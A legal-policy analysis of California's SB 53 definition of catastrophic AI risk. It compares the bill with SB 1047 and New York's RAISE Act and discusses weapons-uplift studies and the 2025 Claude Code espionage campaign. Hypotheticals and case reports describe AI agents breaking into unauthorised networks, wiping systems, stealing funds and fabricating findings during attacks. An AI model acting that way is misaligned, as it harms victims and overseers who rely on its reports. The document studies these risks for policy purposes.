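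The tort standard of proof would matter a lot with the same numbers. If 1,000 attackers each tried once with the model's help, about 15 would succeed, and about 10 of those would have succeeded without it. The chance that the model made the difference in any one successful attack is therefore 5 in 15, or about 33%. A victim's family relying on "but for" causation would lose, because they would need to show a chance above 50%. The model would have to more than double an attacker's chance of success, from 1% to above 2%, to be the more likely explanation.

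SB 53 does not contain that doubling requirement, and adding it would exclude the example. It would also make the result depend on how capable the attacker already was. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% would meet the requirement, while one that raised an expert's from 10% to 18% would not, although helping the expert would add 40 times as many expected deaths.

### The wording of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

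SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. This phrase would have had a much greater legal effect than the corresponding phrase in SB 53. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to take reasonable care to avoid making a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed such a risk.

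"Enable" most naturally means to make something possible, although "materially" suggests that it might also cover making something much easier. "Contribute" is looser. If an attacker could already have killed 60 people and a model's advice let him kill 600, the developer could argue that the model did not enable his attack, but would find it much harder to deny that the model contributed to the deaths.

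New York's legislators used the same phrase when they first passed the RAISE Act, in a definition that began at 100 deaths or serious injuries. But they added a limit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains a clause on harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicts, such as a terrorist who uses a chatbot. Such harm would not count as resulting from the developer's activities unless all of the following were true:

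1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. Other designs, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The attack in the worked example would probably not have met the second condition. A developer that releases a model to millions of users may well foresee that one of them could attempt mass murder, but the attempt is hard to call a *probable* consequence of the release. New York's clause would therefore have excluded many attacks by lone individuals from the definition. SB 53 has no such clause, and an attacker's free choice does not in itself break the link between the developer and the harm.

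The Future of Privacy Forum also concluded that SB 53 is broader on this point, but it made two mistakes about the New York text. It treated the conditions as applying to every harm, when they applied only to harm inflicted by an intervening person and not to harm caused by a model acting by itself. It also wrote that the harm must be one that "could not" have been reasonably prevented, which reverses the third condition. Under the bill, a developer would not have been responsible for an attack that could not have been reasonably prevented.

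Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and they introduced the amending bills in January, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The comparison here is therefore with the New York bill before those amendments.

### Harm caused in combination with other software

Most people use a frontier model through a product, which may come from a different company. The Act's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software", so a developer has to consider what other companies' products might do with its model. When a model causes harm in combination with other software, the Act excludes that harm only if the model "did not materially contribute" to it.

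Suppose a security firm builds an agent on a developer's model, to look for weaknesses in its clients' networks. The agent also includes an attack program that the firm's own engineers wrote. One night, with nobody watching, the agent breaks into companies that are not clients and starts wiping their systems. Whether the exclusion applies depends on what the model did:

- **The model chose the targets and wrote the attack code**, and the firm's program merely passed its commands along. The model materially contributed, and the exclusion does not apply. It makes no difference that another company built and sold the agent.
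- **The firm's program did everything**, and the model only wrote a summary for staff to read in the morning. The exclusion applies, though the developer hardly needs it, because the model did not carry out a cyberattack.
- **The firm's program did the breaking in and wiping, but the model decided the order.** Working through its list at random, the program would have destroyed $900 million of property before the firm stopped it. The model sent it to the most valuable targets first, and it destroyed $1.4 billion.

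In the last case the model added $500 million in damage, which was more than a third of the total and took it over the $1 billion threshold. That looks like a material contribution, even though the attack would have happened without the model. The developer's better defence is that ranking a list of targets is not itself a cyberattack, so the model did none of the things the Act lists.

The exclusion seems almost redundant, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. The main definition refers to the contribution of the developer's activity and the exclusion to that of the model, but it is hard to think of a realistic case in which this difference would matter. The clause may have come from SB 1047, which excluded harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to "the other software's ability" to do the harm. The July 2025 draft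 of SB 53 had no such exclusion in its definition, and legislators added one that summer. It may have been meant mainly to reassure developers.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text has no such statement. The "other software" exclusion probably does not cover a modified model, which is still a model. The original developer would have to argue that its own work did not materially contribute to the harm. That argument is weak if an outside company only removed the model's refusals, because the dangerous knowledge was already in the model. It is stronger if the outside company trained the model on virology.

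### Strict and loose readings

On a strict reading, a risk is material only if it is fairly likely, and a contribution is material only if it makes a large difference. The best textual evidence for this reading is the exclusion for harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" to which the model did not materially contribute. That wording implies that a model can be one cause of a harm without contributing materially to it, so "materially" must require more than causation. This is also another reason to doubt that courts should borrow the tort test, under which even a very minor cause can be a substantial factor. A supporter of the loose reading could reply that the clause describes the combination as the cause of the harm, not the model's own part in it.

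There are also more general arguments for a strict reading. Legislators applied "material" to both the risk and the contribution, and they narrowed the bill repeatedly before passing it. Companies that face penalties should be able to tell what the law requires. The three trade groups made a related complaint about the Act's whistleblower chapter, which protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. They called those terms inherently subjective and warned that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk.

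The phrase "specific and substantial danger" in the whistleblower chapter supports the loose reading. The Legislature would not have needed to add it if every catastrophic risk already met that standard, so a risk can apparently be catastrophic under the Act while being more remote or less definite. But the same chapter also limits how far the loose reading can go. It uses "contributing factor", without "material", for the link between an employee's report and the employer's retaliation, so the drafters evidently knew how to write a weaker causal test than "materially contribute".

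The strongest support for the loose reading is the Act's purpose. Section 5 instructs courts to construe the Act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the findings include alerting policymakers and the public to serious risks among those purposes. Disasters that kill more than 50 people are rare, and no developer would release a model that it thought more likely than not to cause one. If "material" meant "probable", large developers would publish frameworks about risks that never met the definition. A loose reading also burdens developers less than it would have under SB 1047, because under SB 53 a finding that a model poses a catastrophic risk does not by itself stop the developer from releasing it. The developer must follow its own framework and disclose a summary of what it found.

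Liberal construction helps a court choose between plausible meanings, but it does not let the court ignore the word "material", and the findings also refer to balancing the technology's benefits against its risks. Courts seem most likely to adopt a middle reading, in which they consider the chance of a harm together with its size and require a contribution to be more than trivial but not necessarily decisive. On that reading, raising the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.5% would probably present a catastrophic risk if there was a realistic prospect of someone trying, because so many lives are at stake.

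Until a court decides what "material" means, developers' own practices may shape how judges read it. Curl made a similar point about another California law, which requires chatbot companies to take "reasonable measures" to protect minors. Judges often look to prevailing industry practice to decide what is reasonable, so companies have little incentive to do more than their competitors. If all the large developers ignored risks below one in 10,000 a year, the Attorney General would have a harder time persuading a judge that one in 20,000 was material.

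## Expert-level help with weapons, and the exclusion for public information

The Act lists three kinds of conduct, the first of which is giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Act excludes risk from information that the public can already get elsewhere. Most of a model's information about weapons comes from published text, so the clause would cover very little if courts read the exclusion broadly.

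### What the weapons clause covers

The clause covers four kinds of weapon and leaves out conventional ones. If a model helps someone build a truck bomb that kills 90 people at a concert, the harm is large enough and the model's help may have been decisive, but the developer had no catastrophic risk to assess because the bomb uses ordinary explosives. SB 1047 might have covered the bomb because the text on AGORA includes "other grave harms" of comparable severity, a catch-all that SB 53 lacks.

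The Act does not define the four kinds of weapon, so some cases are unclear. For example, an attacker might use ordinary explosives to rupture a factory's tank of poisonous gas, and the gas might kill people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counted deliberate releases of toxic industrial chemicals as chemical attacks, and a court would probably do the same. The study, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, measured how much a model helps non-experts plan attacks. The clause does not cover accidents. If a model helps a vaccine laboratory grow a dangerous virus and the virus escapes, the clause does not apply even if thousands die, because nobody was making a weapon.

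The clause covers help with either creating or releasing a weapon. It therefore covers a model that gives a thief instructions for releasing a weapon he has already stolen, but probably not one that only helps him plan the theft.

Expert-level help with weapons counts even when a human supervises the model. The words "no meaningful human oversight" apply to the second kind of listed conduct, which concerns cyberattacks and crimes. In a typical weapons case, the attacker supervises the model closely, reading and checking every answer and asking for corrections. The help also counts if the developer doesn't know what the user intends, for example because an attacker posed as a student.

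### Two meanings of "expert-level"

"Expert-level" could describe the quality of the help, meaning that the advice is as good as an expert's. It could also describe the skill that the help replaces, meaning that the user can now do something that used to take an expert. The readings come apart in cases like these:

- A chemist with a doctorate asks a model to check his work on a weapon, and it spots his errors as well as a senior colleague would. The advice is expert-level in quality, but the user was already an expert.
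- A beginner gets clumsy advice, some of it wrong, that still carries him past a step that used to need a specialist. The advice is poor by an expert's standards, but it has replaced one.

Because "expert-level" modifies "assistance", the grammar suggests that the term describes the quality of the help. The legislative history suggests instead that it refers to the expertise the conduct would otherwise require. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that, before frontier models, each listed kind of conduct "would have required expert-level knowledge". A court that construes the Act liberally might accept either reading, so a careful developer would test for both.

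Many models would qualify if the quality of their help were the only test. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to rate a model's instruction on a four-point scale, where "expert-level" meant as good as instruction from someone with a doctorate and experience teaching non-experts. The specialists rated it expert-level or higher in 69% of cases for chemical weapons, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological. The researchers concluded that expert-level instruction is now a baseline ability and does not set a model apart.

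*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with one of Anthropic's own weapons thresholds. In April 2026 the company wrote that, on a literal reading of the threshold, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons, but that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about.

### The wording of the exclusion

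SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risk from a frontier model's output when the information is already "publicly accessible" elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". Another foundation model does not count as such a source.

The exclusion covers only information, but an AI agent can also act for its user, such as by ordering supplies or running laboratory equipment. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three computer-based biology tasks: writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA for assembly, and getting DNA orders past sellers' safety screening. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. The agents did best where they could draw on published knowledge, which a developer might call public information. But a user could not have looked up a robot program written for their own experiment.

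"Publicly accessible" is vague, because the Act does not specify who must be able to get the information or how much effort it may take. An article behind a $40 paywall probably qualifies, since anyone can pay. A thesis available only on paper in one university library that admits visitors probably does too. A stolen government document on a hidden website is more doubtful, because people can reach it but nobody with the right to publish it has done so. A web page that its owner took down after the developer copied it for training may not qualify, because the Act uses the present tense and the page is no longer accessible.

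SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, and the wording changed in three places.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get the information | "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | "publicly accessible" | Probably wider, because obscure sources may count |
| In what form | No requirement | "substantially similar form" | Narrower |
| From what source | Any source except a "covered model" or its derivatives | Any source except a foundation model | Narrower |

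The last change means that no rival's foundation model counts as a public source under SB 53, whatever its size and even if anyone can download it free. Under SB 1047, a smaller chatbot that gave the same answer would have counted because it was not a "covered model", which broadly meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train.

AI-written web pages complicate this rule. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the forum is literally a source other than a foundation model, so each posted answer would widen the exclusion for all developers. A court could avoid that result by treating the chatbot as the real source, but only when someone can tell what wrote the page, which is often impossible.

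### Marginal risk and the search engine

The exclusion reflects the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to focus on marginal risk. The report used search engines as its example of an earlier technology to compare models with. The Act uses much the same baseline for information, namely what a person could find without a foundation model.

The committee quoted this advice and then made the comparison itself. It wrote that a search engine might point someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can "synthesize that information and guide a user" in making a previously unknown pathogen. The committee evidently thought this synthesis and guidance made frontier models more dangerous than search engines.

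The passage is a limited guide to the exclusion. It summarises the definition in wording that legislators had already replaced, such as damage to "rights in money or property", so committee staff probably wrote most of it before the exclusion existed. Its example also ends with a previously unknown pathogen. Instructions for making one would not be public on any reading of the exclusion, so the example does not show whether the exclusion applies when a model combines known facts into a plan for a known weapon.

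### Hard cases

| What the model does | Does the exclusion apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a passage from a published textbook | Yes | The information and the form are both the same |
| Explains the passage in simpler words | Probably | A clearer version of one source is still similar, unless the model fills in steps that the author left out |
| Repeats an article that is behind a paywall or in one library | Probably | The public can get it with some money or effort |
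| Combines 30 scattered papers into one plan | Disputed | Each fact is public, but the plan is not |
| Works out why the user's own experiment failed | No | No public source discusses that experiment |

Troubleshooting is the clearest case outside the exclusion. A manual may list ten reasons why a procedure fails, but a model that has seen the user's notes and photographs can tell the user which one applies. That answer is not publicly accessible if nobody has written it yet, even if the user could have asked a human expert on a public forum.

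The case of the 30 papers is harder to decide. The best argument for treating the combined plan as new information rests on the word "form", because papers that contradict one another, omit steps and never mention a weapon do not resemble a single ordered plan. The Act also refers to "a source" in the singular, but that point is weak because the singular generally includes the plural in California's codes. A stronger point is that nearly everything a model has learned was published somewhere. If combining public facts never produced new information, legislators would have listed weapons help as the first kind of conduct and then excluded most of it. Choosing between sources is also expert work, since it can take years of training to know which of two conflicting papers is right.

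On the other side, a developer can argue that putting known facts in a better order, as review articles often do, adds no information. The phrase "substantially similar" allows for some difference, and legislators added the exclusion to answer opponents' objections, so they presumably meant it to cover more than word-for-word copying. Almost every model answer blends several sources, so treating every blend as new would leave the exclusion with almost nothing to cover.

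That is a good objection to treating every synthesis as new, but a court could still treat some as new by borrowing the idea of expertise from the weapons clause. An answer would be substantially similar to public information if an ordinary person with a search engine could have combined the same sources in an afternoon, but not if only a specialist could have chosen, reconciled and ordered them. A developer that wanted a wider exclusion would have to argue to the Attorney General that a complete weapons plan was public because its pieces were.

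### Measuring marginal risk in a laboratory

To measure marginal risk, researchers need to know what people can do without the model. The committee's analysis cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens, and got protocols for making them, within an hour. Gupta and colleagues point out that the exercise had no control group. Some of the students might have found much of the same material with a search engine.

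*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

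The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries on search pages. They could read public forums but not post questions. Their access was close to the Act's baseline of sources "other than a foundation model". Neither group got a protocol or any technical teaching, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group produced them.

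- **All three core tasks:** 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.
- **Growing cells:** 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- **Partial progress:** The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and more people in the AI group completed 21 of them.
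- **All tasks pooled:** In an analysis that the researchers designed after the trial, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI did harm, to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The result does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each step separately, so the trial left out parts of a real project. The participants were novices using models from mid-2025, so the trial gives little idea of what a trained biologist could do with a current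 model.

Even a much larger trial could miss an increase that matters. In the earlier example, a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the standard 5% significance level:

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 7,700

A trial would therefore need more than 15,000 people in total. A developer that reports "no significant uplift" after testing a few dozen volunteers has not ruled out an increase of that size, which could mean dozens of extra expected deaths per attempt.

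A trial like this helps show whether a risk is material, but not whether information is public. Advice on growing cells is widely available online, yet people with AI seem to have done better at growing them. A broad reading of the exclusion would leave out that kind of help, even though it appears to be real.

### Later studies

Studies since then have mostly tested plans and computer work, where AI seems to help more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet.

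Anterola and colleagues explain why a gain like that may not change much overall. An attack requires several steps in a row, and some depend on physical skill and materials. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of making a sound plan, then a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of releasing the weapon effectively. A model raises only the first figure, to 80%.

Without the model: 20% × 5% × 10% = 0.1%

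With the model: 80% × 5% × 10% = 0.4%

The attack still fails 99.6% of the time, but it is four times as likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening the physical barriers, so the 5% and 10% figures may not stay low.

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest planning study, with 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course. Each participant played a fictional attacker and wrote a plan. Some had only a search engine, others had an unreleased frontier model, and a third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which the model had helped with. The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for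 revised ones.

Only the radiological plans met that standard, although the specialists had found expert-level instruction in all four fields. The developers then added safety training and stronger filters, and a repeat test no longer showed material uplift. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are specialists' guesses about what would have worked. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material across a border, at most an early step in creating a weapon, so it is a poor test of what SB 53 covers.

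The most recent trial, in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), used a different baseline. It compared Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan, on paper, the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus that scientists have already rebuilt and described in print. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56.

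Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The novices' low scores limit how much help most of them could have received, but the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show what either model adds beyond a search engine. Beam scored 61% on a question-and-answer test of laboratory work with human pathogens, where 31% beats the median expert, yet nine of the ten novices who used it made no progress.

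### Which baseline to use

Reflection rates Beam's weapons risk as "Limited" because Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models already offer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly recommends comparing a new open model with existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most evaluations do not do this systematically. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, since withholding one more model protects hardly anyone if ten free models already give the same help.

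The trouble is that small increases add up. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the model before it, no developer has to call its own increase material. But after ten releases a 1% chance has become 1% × 1.1^10, or about 2.6%. SB 53 prevents this for information by ruling out every foundation model as a baseline. (The Act may not apply to Beam itself. By a common rule of thumb its initial training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold, though the Act would also count a long run of reinforcement learning.)

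For its own weapons threshold, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, a baseline closer to the Act's, according to Anterola and colleagues. A baseline without AI is getting harder to test because fewer people work without AI each year. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the participants' devices and on the laboratory's network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported using it occasionally.

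## Unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and models that evade control

SB 53 counts a model's cyberattacks and crimes only if they occur with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", according to the enacted text on AGORA. Help with weapons has no such condition. The clause on evading the control of a developer or user requires neither a crime nor a lack of supervision, so it can cover harm that the unsupervised-conduct clause does not.

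### What counts as a cyberattack

The Act does not define "cyberattack". In ordinary use, the word covers breaking into a computer system to steal, spy or destroy, and knocking a system offline from outside. The harm can extend beyond computers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned attacks on power grids in its July 2025 analysis. If an unsupervised agent blacked out a city during a heatwave, the resulting deaths would count toward the harm threshold.

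Permission probably matters to whether a break-in counts as a cyberattack. If a bank hires a security firm to test its defences and the firm's AI agent breaks in as agreed, few people would call that a cyberattack. The bank's permission would not cover the agent if it continued into another company's network, as several models did during tests in 2026.

The definition is harder to apply to an agent that already has access. Suppose a company gives an agent the password to its records, and the agent deletes $1.2 billion worth of them with nobody watching. A court might call the deletion an attack even though nobody broke in, but the word suggests an outsider or at least an enemy, and vandalism is not on the Act's list of crimes.

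A cyberattack does not have to be a crime to be covered, because the test of whether the conduct would be a crime if a human did it applies only to the four crimes that the Act names. The advocacy group ARI misses this when it summarises the clause as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". The difference could matter for government hackers, whose own country's law may allow what they do. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of "the federal government", but not that of hackers who work for a foreign state.

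### How a model could commit theft or murder

Murder and theft depend on the offender's state of mind. A traveller who takes someone else's suitcase, believing it is his, has not stolen it. People disagree about whether an AI model can intend anything, and the Legislature avoided the question by covering model conduct that would be one of the four crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

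The Legislature did not specify what this imaginary human knows or wants. A court could look only at the outward conduct and assume a guilty mind. Or it could imagine a person who had the same instructions and information as the model and acted toward the same apparent goal. The choice can change the result:

- An agent that manages payments relies on a faulty ledger and moves $1.3 billion out of another firm's account, as though the money belonged to its user. Outwardly this is a taking, but a clerk who made the same honest mistake would not be a thief.
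- An agent that controls drug pumps in a hospital makes an arithmetic error and gives 60 patients a fatal dose. A nurse who made that error might have been negligent, but she would not have murdered anyone.
- An agent with orders to raise money tells investors that a fund holds gold, although the accounts in its own files show an empty vault. A person who had read those files would be guilty of theft by false pretense, so this conduct counts either way.

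Imagining a person with the model's information fits the text better than looking only at outward conduct. The conduct must be something that "would constitute the crime" if a human did it, and an honest mistake by a human would not. If courts looked only at outward conduct, almost any deadly accident could become murder. The Act's findings give that approach some support because they mention "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, but legislators could worry about malfunctions in general without treating every one as a crime.

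The evidence would resemble that in a person's trial: the agent's instructions, the files it opened, and the steps it took to hide what it was doing. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, though that text may not reliably explain why they acted.

Imagining a human who knows only what the model knows gives an awkward result when someone deceives the model. Suppose a thief tells an agent that a set of bank accounts belongs to him and has the agent empty them while he sleeps. A human assistant who believed his story would not be guilty of theft, so the agent's conduct might not count as theft either, even though the customers have lost their money. The cyberattack category mostly avoids this problem because the Act does not require imagining a human in the model's place. If the agent had to break into the bank's systems to reach the accounts, it carried out a cyberattack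 whatever the thief had told it.

### What legislators took out

The July 2025 draft, which the committee's analysis sets out, covered much more.

| | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | To "conduct or assist in" one, with or without human direction | Only attacks that the model carries out with no meaningful human involvement |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony" | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
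| Human involvement in the crimes | "Limited human intervention" | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Evading control | Control of the large developer or user | Control of the frontier developer or user |

Legislators changed the rule on cyberattacks most. The July draft covered a model that merely helped a hacker. Legislators then deleted "assist" and applied the supervision test, previously limited to crimes, to cyberattacks as well. They kept "assistance" in the weapons clause, which suggests the deletion was deliberate. The clause therefore seems not to cover a cyberattack in which a person directs the model, even if the model supplies all the skill.

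Limiting the clause to unsupervised attacks fits badly with one of the committee's reasons for listing cyberattacks. The committee wrote that launching a large attack "once required the acumen of a skilled computer scientist", whereas a frontier model can write malicious code and find weaknesses itself. A model that gives a criminal that skill removes the same barrier as one that works alone. The committee also pointed to models' ability to operate "with minimal or no human prompting", and the enacted clause reflects only that reason.

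One argument for the narrower rule is that an attack nobody is directing is new, while criminals have always directed cyberattacks and the criminal law already applies to them. But building a chemical weapon is also a crime that people direct, and the Act covers help with that.

The shorter list of crimes also leaves out arson and kidnapping, which are on California's lists of serious and violent felonies. Suppose an agent that runs the equipment at an oil refinery deliberately starts a fire that destroys $1.5 billion of property and hurts nobody. The July version of the bill would have covered the fire as arson. Under the enacted text, the fire is none of the four listed crimes, and it is hard to call it a cyberattack because the refinery had put the agent in charge of the equipment.

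### How much supervision is meaningful

Because the three nouns all follow "no meaningful human", one meaningful kind of involvement is enough to take conduct outside the clause. Suppose a criminal uses an agent to steal from a bank:

- He chooses the bank, checks the agent's progress every hour and approves the final transfer. His supervision is meaningful, so the theft falls outside the clause.
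- He tells the agent to make as much money as it can and leaves for a week, and the agent picks the bank. This should count. Somebody starts every agent, so if a first instruction were enough supervision, the clause would cover almost nothing.
- He gets 400 requests for approval overnight and clicks yes to each without reading it. He could have stopped the theft, but he did not know what he was approving. Legislators presumably wrote "meaningful" with people like him in mind, so this probably counts too.

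The Act does not specify whose involvement matters, but not everyone's can count. If the bank's security staff spot the agent and fight it for three hours, they are intervening, but it would be absurd for the attack to fall outside the definition because the victim resisted.

The Attorney General could make a further, weak argument that "oversight" means a check by someone trying to prevent harm. A criminal's direction would then not qualify, so the definition would again cover most human-directed attacks. But "supervision" is a neutral word, since a gang leader can supervise a robbery, and on this reading legislators would have achieved very little by deleting "assist".

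The Act has large developers identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and then apply mitigations. A developer's own monitoring is a mitigation, so it makes more sense to assess what the model could do if that monitoring failed than to conclude that there is no catastrophic risk to assess because staff who would notice and stop an attack provide meaningful human oversight. Automated monitoring cannot take conduct outside the clause in any case, because the oversight must be human.

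### The espionage campaign of 2025

A 2025 hacking campaign came close to the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that SB 53 covers. In mid-September, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

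Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic put the human part at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence in the full report, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

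The details in the full report support its heading "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision", although the announcement describes an attack "without substantial human intervention", which sounds as though it would meet the clause. People decided whether a break-in went ahead at all, and their approvals were still decisions to attack even though they took little time.

The best counterargument is that the people may not have understood what they were approving. The model frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so a supervisor who relied on its summaries could have been badly misinformed. But Anthropic also wrote that the attackers therefore had to check the results carefully, which counts as supervision.

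The campaign therefore probably falls outside the unsupervised-conduct clause. The July draft would have covered it, because the model clearly conducted or assisted in a cyberattack. Four to six human decisions would also count as "limited human intervention" under that draft, though the phrase applied only to crimes.

Anthropic inferred its figures from patterns of activity and could see only the use of Claude, so it may have missed work the hackers did elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that security critics were sceptical. If Anthropic overstated the model's share of the work, people were more involved and the campaign falls further outside the clause.

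Other parts of the definition would have been hard to meet as well:

- **Harm.** Anthropic reported no deaths and gave no cost, and copied data may not count as lost property at all.
- **Single incident.** The hackers attacked about 30 separate organisations, which a court might treat as 30 incidents.
- **Frontier model.** Anthropic did not name the version of Claude or give its training computation, so whether it passed 10^26 operations is unknown.

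The Act was also not yet in force, but the campaign makes a worse one easier to foresee. If the hackers made four to six decisions per target, they made 120 to 180 for 30 targets. Hackers attacking 3,000 targets would have to make 12,000 to 18,000 decisions or let the model proceed on its own. In 2025 Anthropic called the model's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but a developer testing a newer model cannot assume that this obstacle remains.

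### The Binance theft of 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) describes it as possibly the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Fadilpašić, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*, 2026). North Korea denies responsibility.

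The thieves who hacked Binance spent five months getting into employees' computers, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 20 October they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script that drained the wallets.

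| Part of the definition | What is known | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in property lost | About $6.3 billion stolen | Yes |
| Single incident | One run of transfers that lasted nearly four hours | Yes |
| Frontier model | Press accounts do not name the model behind the tool | Unknown |
| Cyberattack or crime by the model | The tool played a part in the takeover of 20 October, but its exact role is not public | Unknown |
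| No meaningful human involvement | People planned the operation and launched the final script | Very probably not |
| Evading control | The thieves turned the tool against Binance | Doubtful |
| Material contribution | Depends on what the tool did and who made the model | Unknown |

The amount of harm is not in serious doubt. By 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. Even if Binance recovers all of that, the loss is:

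$6.3 billion − $2.85 billion = $3.45 billion

In Binance's *Security Incident Update*, the company promised to cover all losses, but that only moves the loss from the customers to Binance.

The model's role is much less clear. The tool may have had wide access to Binance's network, which the thieves could have used themselves, and the model may have done little that ordinary software could not. Or the thieves may have given an agent a goal and let it work out how to reach the two developers' machines. If the thieves directed the agent as it worked, the takeover was a supervised attack and falls outside the clause.

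The takeover itself could count as unsupervised only if the agent worked alone. The thieves then carried out the theft, but the definition does not require the model to do the final damage. The Attorney General could argue that the $6.3 billion loss arose from the unsupervised takeover nine days earlier. The developer could reply that the theft was a separate incident run by people. It could also dispute how much its model contributed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

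Some of these facts may never become public. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reported that Binance's findings were preliminary and an independent review would follow, but that the company would keep some technical details secret so other attackers could not use them.

On the facts so far, the theft probably does not fit the definition because people were in charge of it, even though it was more than six times the property threshold. Under the July draft, the tool's part in the takeover would probably have been enough to meet the definition if the tool ran on a model that the draft covered, because that draft included assisting in a cyberattack.

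### What it means to evade control

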